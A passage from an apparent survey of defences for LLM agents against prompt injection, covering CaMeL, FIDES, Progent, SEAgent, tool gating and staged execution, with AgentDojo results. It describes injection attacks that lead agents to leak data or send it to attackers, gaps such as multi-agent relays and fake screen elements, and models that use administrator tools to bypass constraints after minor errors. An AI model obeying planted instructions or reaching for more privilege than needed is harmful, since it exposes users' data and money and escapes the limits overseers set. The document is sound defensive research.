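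The support agent can't work this way, because it has to send replies after reading emails. Dongol also examines approvals. If a staff member's approval covers the next email of any kind, an injected call can use that approval to send private data, and the check then blocks the reply the staff member wanted to send. Approving the exact text prevents this. An attacker who can time the messages could still learn whether a secret matches the approved text exactly, which would rarely matter to a shop.

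All these designs still depend on the privileged model. A planner that misunderstands the shop's refund rules will write a program that breaks them, and the interpreter will run it. A planner with aims of its own is more dangerous, because the tags don't protect against it. CaMeLoT, for example, classifies a value written directly into the program as trusted, so a planner that typed in its own account number would pass a check on sources. CaMeL makes the agent's safety independent of the model that reads strangers' text, but only policies that ignore the tags and check the action itself can make it independent of the planner too. A list of approved accounts or a nightly cap, for example, would still limit the loss.

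### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces with 97 ordinary tasks in four areas: office work, banking, travel booking and the chat service Slack. It also has about 35 attacker's goals, such as sending money to a given account. Testers pair each goal with every task in the same area and hide instructions for it in the files, messages or web pages the agent will read. Software then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the ordinary tasks without any defence, GPT-4.1 completed 75% and GPT-5.5 completed 89%.

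Tallam and Miller give CaMeL's own completion rate as 67%. Later reruns with its policies switched on produced lower rates. Garby and colleagues reran it on the banking tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) and *Kairos* (2026), which each propose a rival defence, covered all four areas. Nikolaou and colleagues tested it without attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Rerun of CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
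|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues, banking only | 37.5% | None of 588 completed runs |
| *SecureClaw* | 29.9% | None of 629 |
| *Kairos* | About 40% | 0.4% |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | 50.5% | Not tested |

The models and set-ups differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable. CaMeL stopped practically every attack in the three reruns that included attacks, but in all four reruns it completed only about half the tasks or fewer. In the banking reruns, the policies caused much of the drop in completed tasks. Without them, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with one model and 71% with another.

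The policies halve the agent's usefulness, and switching them off let through only five attacks in 622 completed runs. This test may understate their value, because AgentDojo dates from 2024 and its attacks were not aimed at CaMeL. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 banking pairs of user task and attack, the attack needs a tool call that the user's task would never put in the plan, so planning in advance defeats it without any policy. The policies matter for the other 47 pairs and against attackers who know the plan and tamper with its data.

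The test also can't show whether a design guarantees security or the model happened to resist the attacks. GPT-5.5 with no defence resisted all 949 attacks that Peters-Gill and colleagues tried. They warn against reading this as general robustness, since stronger attacks have beaten every frontier model. *The Same Zero* (2026) gives the example of one set of defences that depended on the model's behaviour and let through no attacks on one test, 1.9% on AgentDojo's banking tasks and 6.2% on a third, very small test.

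Running two models also takes more time and money. Tallam and Miller estimate that checking ten emails could take over ten seconds, which would annoy a customer in a live chat but hardly matters for a job that runs overnight. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) puts the overhead of a CaMeL-style design at 1.88 times the undefended agent's tokens, the word fragments that providers charge for.

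### FIDES and simpler patterns

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which keeps the usual loop in which a planner model chooses one action at a time. It hides a tool's result behind a variable name only if showing the result would bring untrusted text into the planner's prompt. When the planner needs information from the hidden text, it can query a quarantined model and restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse an untrusted paragraph, because one bit is too little to carry an instruction.

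On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended planner and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies on. AgentDojo's software counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and ruled them out. FIDES completed 41% to 59% of tasks, depending on the area, compared with 70% to 99% for the undefended planner. FIDES did better with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

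The zero is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers marked as untrusted exactly the data fields that AgentDojo's attacks use. A company would have to guess where attackers might write. The FIDES proof also covers only direct flows of data, so an outsider who sees which tools the agent calls may still infer private information from its choices.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models. They recommend narrower agents, designed so that untrusted input cannot trigger any consequential action once the agent has read it. Their six patterns for doing this differ mainly in which abilities the agent loses.

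| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Reacting to anything the actions return |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading untrusted data | Changing the plan; injected text can still alter what the calls contain |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, say, only yes or no | Free comparison between documents |
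| Dual model | The planner handles untrusted text only by name | Seeing the material it is working on |
| Code, then execute (CaMeL) | The planner writes a full program in advance | Improvising; the planner must know the format of every result beforehand |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the request before the model writes its answer | Answers that reflect details of the request |

The simplest pattern might be enough for much of the support agent's work. The model could sort each email into "refund", "where is my parcel?" or "something else", and ordinary software could do the rest. Customers with unusual problems would have to wait for staff to arrive in the morning.

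### Agents that call other agents

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, in which a coordinating agent gave work to a database agent and a messaging agent. The user asked the system to send a summary of all job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address.

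The database agent and the coordinator both correctly treated the planted text as data. But the coordinator's program inserted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose privileged model treated the whole request as coming from its user. That model wrote a program that sent the data to both Julie and the attacker. The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy of two or more agents has this weakness if even one tool returns untrusted data.

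Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into an instruction part and a data part. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Averaged over five models, attacks on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. On a second set of multi-agent tasks, ordinary CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points even with no policies switched on, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. Task completion fell less for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

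With the same change, a note from the support agent could no longer determine what actions the shop's finance agent takes. But the finance agent's quarantined model would still read the note, which could persuade it to answer "yes" when asked whether a $5,000 refund is justified.

### Who writes the policies

CaMeL's developers concede, in a passage Willison quotes, that users have to write the security policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has two decades of experience with application security, still has trouble with Amazon's cloud permission settings and doubts that ordinary users will do better. If the system asks them to approve everything the policies don't cover, they may start agreeing without reading.

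Tallam and Miller expect large companies, with hundreds of tools, to accumulate duplicate and contradictory rules. They suggest sorting actions by risk. Reading public data would need only a basic check, changes within the user's own files might need a quick confirmation, and irreversible actions would get the full checks and stronger approval. They report no measurements of CaMeL with these tiers.

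The burden is much lighter for an agent with a fixed job. The shop needs rules for only a few tools, and it can write them once and test them. Small errors in those rules still matter. In the example of order 5521, failing to check that the sender is the buyer would let strangers trigger refunds on other people's orders.

CaMeLoT adds rules about the order of events, which CaMeL cannot easily express because it checks one call at a time. CaMeLoT converts the planner's program into a simplified model of every path the program could take, and checks the rules against that model before any tool runs. A shop could require that the agent look up an order before refunding it, or that every message it opens eventually get a reply. If a program fails the check, the planner receives the path that would break the rule and tries again, with no partly completed work to undo.

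These checks also catch some of the planner's mistakes. In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' tests, a hurried user told a security agent to skip the approval and cut a computer off from the network, and CaMeLoT rejected the resulting plan. But CaMeLoT can't replace CaMeL's checks during the run. It reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies, and most of the other six depended on facts that nobody knows before the run, such as who can read a file at that moment.

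### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

A planner that has not seen a to-do list cannot write a program to complete the items on it. According to Costa and colleagues, the right actions depend on the data in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but in over 40% of its banking and Slack tasks.

FIDES handles some of these by letting a quarantined model choose from a list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding an email. An attacker can influence the choice but cannot add an action to the list. Garby and colleagues object that once a system lets small answers through, nobody can tell on a given run whether an answer is harmless or part of a leak, and that many small answers can add up to a large leak.

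Their own agent, Randori, lets the planner declare in advance that it will trust a particular piece of data for a particular purpose, such as a bill the user wants paid. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice the rate of CaMeL with policies on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacked runs went wrong. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file said, and the attacker had replaced the file. No check on where data came from can catch this, because the user chose to trust the file.

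The planner can also undo the protection by accident. In two of the banking runs with CaMeL's policies turned off, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that read each instruction and called whichever tool it named, so the attacker's file determined the agent's actions.

The objection has no good answer yet for open-ended work. An agent looking for the cause of a software fault has to read the code before it can decide what to do next. Dongol's proofs exclude agents whose model chooses every call as it goes, as Codex and similar coding agents do, because there is no fixed plan to compare them with.

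Christodorescu and colleagues add that CaMeL and FIDES assume tools with a clear meaning, such as "send email". An agent that works through a screen has only clicks and keystrokes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* reports that a fake cookie banner fooled a CaMeL-style agent of this kind. The agent had already planned to click on such a banner, so the attacker only had to supply one.

### Harm done by text alone

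An attacker who can't choose the agent's actions may still influence what it tells the user. Costa and colleagues note that when a user asks for a summary of three emails, instructions in one of them could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. Tallam and Miller worry that a summary could repeat a planted line telling the reader to forward a file. CaMeL allows both, because showing text to the user is part of the plan.

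Tallam and Miller suggest having another program scan every output for suspicious instructions, but a scan catches them only with some probability, so the guarantee is lost. A stricter policy could require the text itself to come from trusted sources, but then the agent couldn't summarise emails from strangers. Garby and colleagues accept such cases as the limit of what data tracking can achieve. They point out that several independently built systems fail on the same few examples, including hotel reviews that an agent quotes word for word to its user.

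The shop can avoid most of the problem by having the agent fill in prepared replies with an order number and a delivery date from the order system, instead of letting a model write freely. An injected email then cannot make the agent promise a replacement that the morning shift would send out. The replies will be stiffer, and some customers will write back to say that the agent has not answered their question.

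## Attack tests: restricted permissions compared with trained behaviour

CaMeL and similar designs require developers to rebuild an agent around a plan it makes in advance. Developers can instead keep the agent's existing loop and put an enforcement point between the model and its tools. This works even for agents that choose each action as they go, but untrusted text still reaches the model that chooses them.

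Several research groups have tested such limits with simulated attacks. Others have tested how well models behave when nothing outside them restricts their choices.

### Five levels of restriction

A developer can restrict an agent's permissions at five levels:

- Visible tools. The harness leaves a tool off the list it sends to the model, and refuses any call to a tool that is not on the list.
- The current step. The agent has the tool, but can use it only at certain points in the task.
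- Arguments. The agent can call the tool only with certain values, such as particular recipients or amounts.
- Data returned. The tool returns only the fields that the task needs.
- Inheritance. A sub-agent receives some of its parent's permissions, and never more than the parent has.

For the overnight support agent, a policy that covers all five might look like this:

```
Visible tools   read_message, look_up_order, refund, reply
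                Refuse calls to anything else.

This step       refund: only after look_up_order for the same email,
                once per order, and only if tonight's refunds stay
                within $1,000
                reply: once per email

Arguments       look_up_order: the buyer must be the email's sender
                refund: the order just looked up, up to $100 and no
                more than its price, to the card that paid
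                reply: to the sender, in the same thread

Data returned   look_up_order: items, price, delivery status
                Leave out the address and the card number.

Sub-agents      translator: one message, no tools
                others: at most what the support agent has, with one
                $1,000 limit for all of them together
```

Each level stops something the others miss. For example, if a thief has broken into a customer's email account, the thief's emails pass every rule about senders and recipients. The thief still can't get the customer's home address, because the agent never receives it. The agent doesn't need the card number either, since the payment software fills it in.

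### Rules that a model writes for each task

The shop can write its policy once because the agent does the same job every night, but a general assistant needs new rules for every request. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote those rules.

A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to particular tools with particular arguments. Rules that forbid a call take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it normally returns an explanation to the agent, which can continue with the user's task.

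In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to do whatever a to-do email from Alice says. The model first writes a policy that allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack, so the model proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model narrows the rule so that the agent can post only to that user. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker.

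This email might also fool the model that writes the policy. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one using an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether one set of logical conditions implies another. If the old policy already allowed everything the new one allows, the change takes effect automatically. Any other change needs approval, even if it removes more permissions than it adds. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that malicious text in a tool's output may lead Progent to loosen its own rules. The solver can't prevent the model from proposing looser rules, but it ensures that they don't take effect without approval.

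Progent lowered the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, another set of simulated attacks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without it. A simpler defence had a model choose a list of tools before the task began. It stopped fewer attacks and let agents complete fewer tasks, because it could only remove a tool entirely or leave it unrestricted.

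These headline figures don't measure how well the solver works, because Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's verdict therefore never blocked an update, even one that would allow an attack, and the low rate depended on the policy-writing model rarely proposing such updates.

Comparing the settings separates the effects of restricted permissions and trained behaviour more clearly. The model writes the initial policy before the agent reads any untrusted text, so injected text can't influence it. That policy alone, without updates, reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%, so most of the reduction didn't depend on a model resisting attacks. Refusing all updates that expanded permissions brought the rate slightly below 1.0%, and having a person review the initial policy and every expansion brought it to zero. Only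 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to consider.

The agent's model also made a large difference. The 39.9% figure is for agents running on GPT-4o. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. Training and permissions thus each reduced the success rate.

Most of the remaining failures on Agent Security Bench involved malicious tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of tools the task needed. Rules written by people who knew which tools to trust stopped all of these attacks. Progent doesn't address attacks that stay within the task's permissions, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product.

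### Hiding risky tools until the task needs them

Progent lets the model request a forbidden call and then refuses it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes risk-aware causal gating, which hides a risky tool until the task needs it and somebody has authorised its use.

Each tool is labelled with the facts it requires, the facts it establishes and its risk level. A risky tool also lists the facts that authorise it. For example, a tool for sending email might require a confirmed recipient. At each step, ordinary software searches for the most efficient chain of tools from the known facts to the goal and shows the model only the next tool or tools in that chain. If the next tool lacks authorisation, the software shows a tool that can establish it, such as a confirmation step. If no such tool exists, it shows no risky tool and requests help.

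The software scores each chain by adding a risk penalty to the number of steps, and it prefers lower scores. The penalty is a weight chosen by the operator, multiplied by 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for a medium-risk tool and 4 for a high-risk tool. With a weight of 2, a high-risk tool adds 8 to the score, so the software accepts up to seven extra steps to avoid it.

Iyer and Babu tested the method on 182 tasks with a library of 100 tools. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looked useful before anyone had authorised it, and they attacked each of those tasks with three differently worded injections. The agent in the main test was a simple program that followed an injection whenever the tool the attacker wanted was visible to it.

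| What the agent could see | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 tools | 100% | 100% |
| Ten tools chosen by keyword | 100% | 100% |
| Every tool whose required facts were known | 75% | 100% |
| The next tools in the shortest chain, ignoring risk | 25% | 100% |
| Causal gating, risk weight 2 | 0% | 100% |
| Causal gating, risk weight 0.5 | 0% | 89% |

The last row shows that a smaller penalty for risk led to more wrongful refusals. The software chose a short route through a dangerous tool, the authorisation check then hid that tool, and the agent got stuck. Half of the tasks that needed authorisation failed this way. With the larger penalty, the software took a longer route that established authorisation first.

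Iyer and Babu repeated the comparison with seven real models, and gating reduced successful attacks from 25% to zero with each. The identical rates are probably weak evidence about the models, because the harness forced them to call a tool where possible and let them choose only from the next tools in the chain. The researchers also wrote all the tasks, risk labels and attacks themselves, and the 25% is the 20 of 80 tasks that contained a dangerous shortcut.

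The zero success rate for attacks follows almost directly from the design, since an agent can't call a tool that the harness withholds. It holds only if attackers can't forge the facts used to authorise a tool call. When Iyer and Babu let injected text mark a recipient as confirmed, for instance, the success rate returned to 25%.

### Following information between tools and agents

An attack can also pass through several agents, each of which seems to be doing its job. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with mandatory access control, in which central rules apply to every program and none can relax them.

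Their system, SEAgent, labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and whether its output is trustworthy or private. It labels agents and databases too. As a task proceeds, SEAgent records which tool or agent passed information to which other, and checks each new call against forbidden paths. Three of its rules are:

- Unfiltered information from outside must not lead to a moderately or highly sensitive action that writes or executes something.
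- Sensitive personal data must not lead to an email.
- An unverified agent must not cause anything beyond a low-sensitivity action, even by asking another agent to do it.

On AgentDojo, the rules reduced the attack success rate from 39.1% to zero. They also stopped every attack in InjecAgent, an older test set that the researchers extended with attacks through poisoned databases. Undefended agents had failed between 7% and 80% of those tests, depending on the type of attack.

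Ji and colleagues found no large test set for attacks between agents, so they demonstrated SEAgent's protection on one case. A malicious web-browsing agent told a smart-lock agent to unlock a door, and SEAgent blocked the call because the path to it began with an unverified agent. The example shows how the rule works, but it can't show how many such attacks the rule would stop or how many legitimate requests it would refuse.

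The researchers measured usefulness on API-Bank, a separate set of 214 tasks. SEAgent wrongly refused two, or 5.1% of the tasks involving three or more tools. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. In a second run, which tested SEAgent's memory component, average accuracy fell from 73.0% to 68.3%, and accuracy on two-tool tasks fell from 74.4% to 50.0%.

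These results don't show how many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks an agent can still complete under the rules that stopped the attacks. The loss could be large, because many of those tasks require the agent to act on outside text, such as paying a bill described in a file. The rule about unfiltered information would also block all the shop's refunds, as an overly strict CaMeL policy would. SEAgent can ask a person instead of refusing, or check particular arguments, so the shop could write a narrower rule.

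SEAgent also allows any call that matches none of its rules, which is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. If somebody mistakenly labels the refund tool as low-sensitivity, these rules will allow refunds triggered by injected instructions.

### Actions that only some requests need

A fixed label also can't capture an action that is right for one request and wrong for another. Such actions are common in skills, the bundles of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an agent. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public skill for tracking periods of concentrated work. When a user asks for a graph of the past week, the skill also instructs the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram and to collect details of the user's computer and command history.

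SkillScope looks for such actions by mapping everything a skill can do and generating requests that would trigger each suspicious step. For each request, it runs the skill with and without the step. A step counts as over-privileged if the request doesn't authorise it or the task succeeds without it. Language models make many of these judgements. In a test on 200 skills that people had labelled, SkillScope found 95 of the 100 over-privileged ones and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 100. It flagged 6,590 of 68,312 public skills, or almost 10%.

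SkillScope then rewrites the skill so that the step runs only when a request requires it. Across the 95 skills it had correctly flagged, this cut cases of over-privileged actions by 88.6%, from 472 to 54. The agent still completed all 249 legitimate tasks. When Wu and colleagues instead removed the offending steps, the agent completed only 144, because some requests needed them.

This limit is only partly structural because SkillScope writes the condition into the skill's instructions, which the agent's model has to interpret and follow. Wu and colleagues found that agents sometimes missed a condition among other complicated instructions. In further tests on four commercial coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, over-privileged actions fell by 86% to 90%.

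| System | Who or what applies the limit | Harmful or unneeded actions, before and after | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal gating | Software, using labels that people wrote | 100% to 0% of attacks | None lost at the better setting, 11% at the worse one |
| SEAgent | Software, using rules that people wrote | 39.1% to 0% of attacks | Two wrongful refusals on a different set of tasks |
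| Progent | Software, using rules that a model wrote | 39.9% to 1.0% of attacks | Little change |
| SkillScope | Mostly the agent's model, following written conditions | 472 to 54 actions | None of 249 lost |

The tests differ too much to rank the systems, but the results fit their designs. The zeros come from systems in which people set the rules and software enforces them. Some attacks or unneeded actions remained where a model had to write or follow the rules. Progent also reached zero when a person reviewed the rules the model had written.

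### Models that choose stronger tools than they need

These limits would matter little if models reliably chose the least powerful tool for the job. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using 544 scenarios with no attacker. Each scenario offered six tools that could all complete the task. Three had narrow permissions, and the other three went further than necessary, for example by using administrator access or skipping a safety check.

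Each narrow tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, the first time the model called it, and worked on the next attempt. The researchers counted how often a model used a stronger tool within five turns while it still had a narrow one left to try. In one case, a small model tried to enrol a student in a biology course through the normal system and was told to retry. Instead, it used an administrator's tool that bypassed the usual constraints to force the enrolment through.

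Six of the eleven models used a stronger tool than they needed in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for the small open model Qwen3-8B, just under 10% for GPT-5.2 and under 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released more capable models, which may do better.

The stronger models mostly turned to more powerful tools after narrower ones failed. GPT-5.2 chose a more powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. The measure is strict, since a person might also give up on the normal route after two errors. But an unattended agent will encounter many temporary errors with nobody there to tell it to wait.

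General safety training didn't reliably reduce agents' unnecessary use of stronger tools. Yang and colleagues used a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests, and it reduced one model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%. However, the same model's unnecessary use of stronger tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. In a second model, it fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. Refusing harmful requests and choosing the narrower of two permitted tools seem to be largely separate skills.

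The researchers also told models to prefer the tool with the fewest permissions and to retry at the same level before moving up. This reduced the problem, but less so once tools began to fail. Training on the specific behaviour worked better. It gave a model full reward for finishing with narrow tools, a small reward for moving up after trying all of them, and a penalty for moving up sooner. This training cut Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss of general ability.

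Even after this training, the model used an unnecessarily strong tool in more than a quarter of scenarios. Removing the stronger tools would have prevented this, and every task could still have been done. In a real deployment, some tasks do need the stronger tools, so the developer has to know which tasks those are or have the agent request access when needed.

### Injection tests on recent models

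The best recent models are much better at resisting attackers. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents in July 2026 with 72 scenarios in which a web page or tool result contained malicious instructions. An attack succeeded if the agent did something irreversible and harmful, such as sending out private data or committing fraud. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, for 720 attempts on each model in each setting.

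| Models | Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models | Permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | None of 720 for each model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |

In auto mode and Auto-review, an automated reviewer can block the agent's calls. The reviewer reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 137 to 42. Claude had almost no successful attacks left to prevent. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it means about two successes in 2,160 attempts, too few to show whether auto mode helped. Differences between the models mattered more than the reviewer in this test, since Claude with its permission checks bypassed resisted attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol with a reviewer.

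The 0.09% is also lower than Progent's 1.0% on AgentDojo, but Progent was protecting GPT-4o, a much older model, against different attacks, so the gap doesn't show that training is the better defence.

The comparison between the two companies needs some caution. Anthropic paid for the test and published the results, although it did not see the scenarios in advance. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not in the results. This could have made the test harder for newer Claude models, if they share its weaknesses, or easier, if Anthropic had since fixed them. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection for both companies' agents, which left out safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

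### What a fixed set of attacks cannot show

With no successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4% at the usual 95% confidence level, if the attempts were independent. But ten runs of the same attack are not independent. Counting only the 72 different scenarios raises the upper limit to about 4%, and this limit applies only to attacks drawn from the same source.

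A real attacker can keep trying. According to manveerc's *The Prompt Injection Problem*, Anthropic's safety document for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives a success rate of 8% for a single attack on an agent operating a computer with all safeguards on, and 50% with unlimited attempts. The same model had a rate of 0% in coding environments, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

Attackers can change their methods. Ji and colleagues note that adaptive attackers have defeated many earlier defences that relied on trained models. A fixed set of test attacks can't measure how a model would respond to an attack that somebody later designs for it. It also leaves out harm that occurs without an attacker, such as the unnecessary use of administrator tools.

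Structural limits allow a more demanding test, in which the tester assumes that the agent obeys the attacker, as Muruaga and Iyer and Babu did. The shop can test its refund rule this way by requesting a payment to the wrong card and checking that the software refuses. The result will still hold after the shop switches models. The shop has no equally conclusive test of whether the model can tell when a customer is lying about a lost parcel.

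## Prototype systems that hold actions back until they are approved

In staged execution, the agent prepares each action in a private copy or a queue, and other software carries it out only after someone approves it. This gives the reviewer time to catch mistakes that a check on the action's arguments would miss. Such a check can block a refund to the wrong card, for example, but not a refund for a parcel that arrived safely.

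Most prototypes borrow the idea of a transaction from databases. A transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect (commit) or are all undone (roll back). *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies this idea to a whole agent task. The task commits only if it meets its conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back its effects or compensates for them. Compensation is a new action that makes up for an old one, such as cancelling a hotel booking and paying the fee.

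### From tool call to approved action

For the overnight support agent, staged execution could work like this:

1. Sort the actions. Software classifies each tool call by whether someone can undo it and where its effect goes. Staff can delete an internal note on a ticket, but nobody can unsend an email to a customer.
2. Do the reversible work in private. The agent tags tickets and writes replies in a drafts folder that customers can't see. A coding agent would use a separate branch of the code. Some services also offer a dry run, which reports what a call would do without doing it.
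3. Summarise the effects. Software lists what would change, using its own record of the tool calls and not the agent's description of them.
4. Get approval for exact parameters. The approval covers one action with fixed details, and it expires.
5. Let a separate component act. This component holds the refund key, which the agent never has, and it carries out only what matches an approval.
6. Keep a way back. The system saves the old version of whatever it changes, or a compensating action where one exists.

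An approval in step 4 might look like this:

```
Action       refund
Order        4310
Amount       $38.50
To           the card that paid for order 4310
Approved     08:12, by the morning supervisor
Valid        once, until 08:42
```

If the agent later asks for $380.50, or for the same refund a second time, the component finds no matching approval and refuses.

### Twelve approvals instead of 300

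Suppose the agent makes 300 tool calls on a quiet night. It reads messages, orders and delivery records in 190 of them, and writes drafts, tags and internal notes in 98. The other 12 calls, eight replies and four refunds, have irreversible external effects.

| When the system asks for approval | Approvals that night |
|---|---|
| Before every tool call | 300 |
| Before every call that changes something | 110 |
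| Before every irreversible external effect | 12 |
| Once per customer, with the refund and reply together | 8 |

At half a minute each, 300 approvals would take someone two and a half hours during the night, while 12 would take six minutes in the morning. The time saved depends on the private copy. If the support system had no drafts folder and overwrote old tags, the 98 writes would need approval too.

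### Reversibility as the rule

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks reversibility as the most important criterion for deciding how far to automate an action, because it "converts an error into a cost". *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) applies a similar rule to twelve classes of action, treating a draft email as fully reversible and a payment as irreversible.

Many actions are harder to classify. *Can You Undo It* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. The system must have a full record of that state, the actor must already have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message fails the last condition because people may have already read it.

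Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes. They put 62.1% in the lowest class, which covers reading, and 21.5% in the highest, which covers irreversible effects. The labels are debatable. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with an AI's help, only 75 kept the same rating and 67 were rated higher. One reason was disagreement over whether an outsider might have noticed the change a tool made.

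They also replayed 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary simulated tasks, which contained 8,761 tool calls. Their rule would have paused 1,904 calls, or about 22%. A cruder rule, pausing every call that wrote anything, would have paused 1,895. Sorting by reversibility did not reduce the number of pauses in these runs because few of the writes were fully reversible. A company that wants fewer approvals therefore has to make more writes reversible first, by adding drafts, copies or delays.

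Restoring a saved copy of a file isn't always a safe way to undo a change. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, it also erased edits that someone else had made since the copy was saved. Merging the two versions worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits.

### GoEX and undoing actions afterwards

An earlier system, proposed by Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *GoEX*, let the agent act first and then let the user keep or undo the result. They argued that people find it easier to judge a result than the code that will produce it.

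For web services, GoEX pairs each action with an undo action. Developers can supply the pairs, or a language model can write the undo action, in which case GoEX records whether it worked. For databases, the user can have a model write a reverse operation, which may be wrong, or have the database hold the transaction open until the user commits it. Holding it open guarantees that the change can be undone, but other users may have to wait. For files, GoEX uses Git, which programmers use to keep old versions of their code.

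Patil and colleagues recognised that some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone after a short time. For these they proposed damage confinement, a coarse form of least privilege. For example, a user might let an agent read email but not send it. GoEX also keeps credentials in a local vault and retrieves only those for the service that the user's request mentions. The paper describes a design and does not test how often the undo actions work.

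### A filesystem that stages every change

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of problems with coding agents that work directly on people's files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 pointed out a weakness. Among the cases of harm or attack with a known outcome, 40% involved a loss that was at least partly permanent.

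Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reported incidents. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent run without asking for approval, a setting some call YOLO mode. In 31, including six of those 80, the approval prompt gave too little information to judge the action. For instance, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Because these counts come from incident reports, they can't be used to estimate how often approval fails in general.

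The researchers then built YoloFS, a filesystem that stages all of an agent's changes. The agent sees its changes as if they were real, but the original files stay as they were, and only the user can commit the changes to them. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so that the agent can go back if something looks wrong.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code-checking tool that deleted source files. Claude Code alone let the damage happen in ten. With YoloFS, Claude Code detected and undid the damage in eight. In the other three it accepted the damage, but the changes were still staged, so the user could reject them. In one of these three, a script copied a project for release and then deleted the original source folder, and the model treated the deletion as normal behaviour.

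The eight corrections depended on the model's judgement. The original files would have stayed safe without it, but a user would still have had to spot the missing folder before committing. Spotting it was easy in these projects, which had 10 to 41 lines of code. In a separate speed test, YoloFS staged more than 100,000 files while building the Linux kernel, too many for anyone to check one by one.

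YoloFS also reduced how often Claude Code asked for approval. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time and averaged 0.4 prompts per task, compared with 98% and 0.9 prompts without it. Codex, which used its own sandbox, completed every task and also averaged 0.4 prompts. The test software approved every request, so these figures don't show whether people would refuse the right ones.

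### Holding outside effects until the task commits

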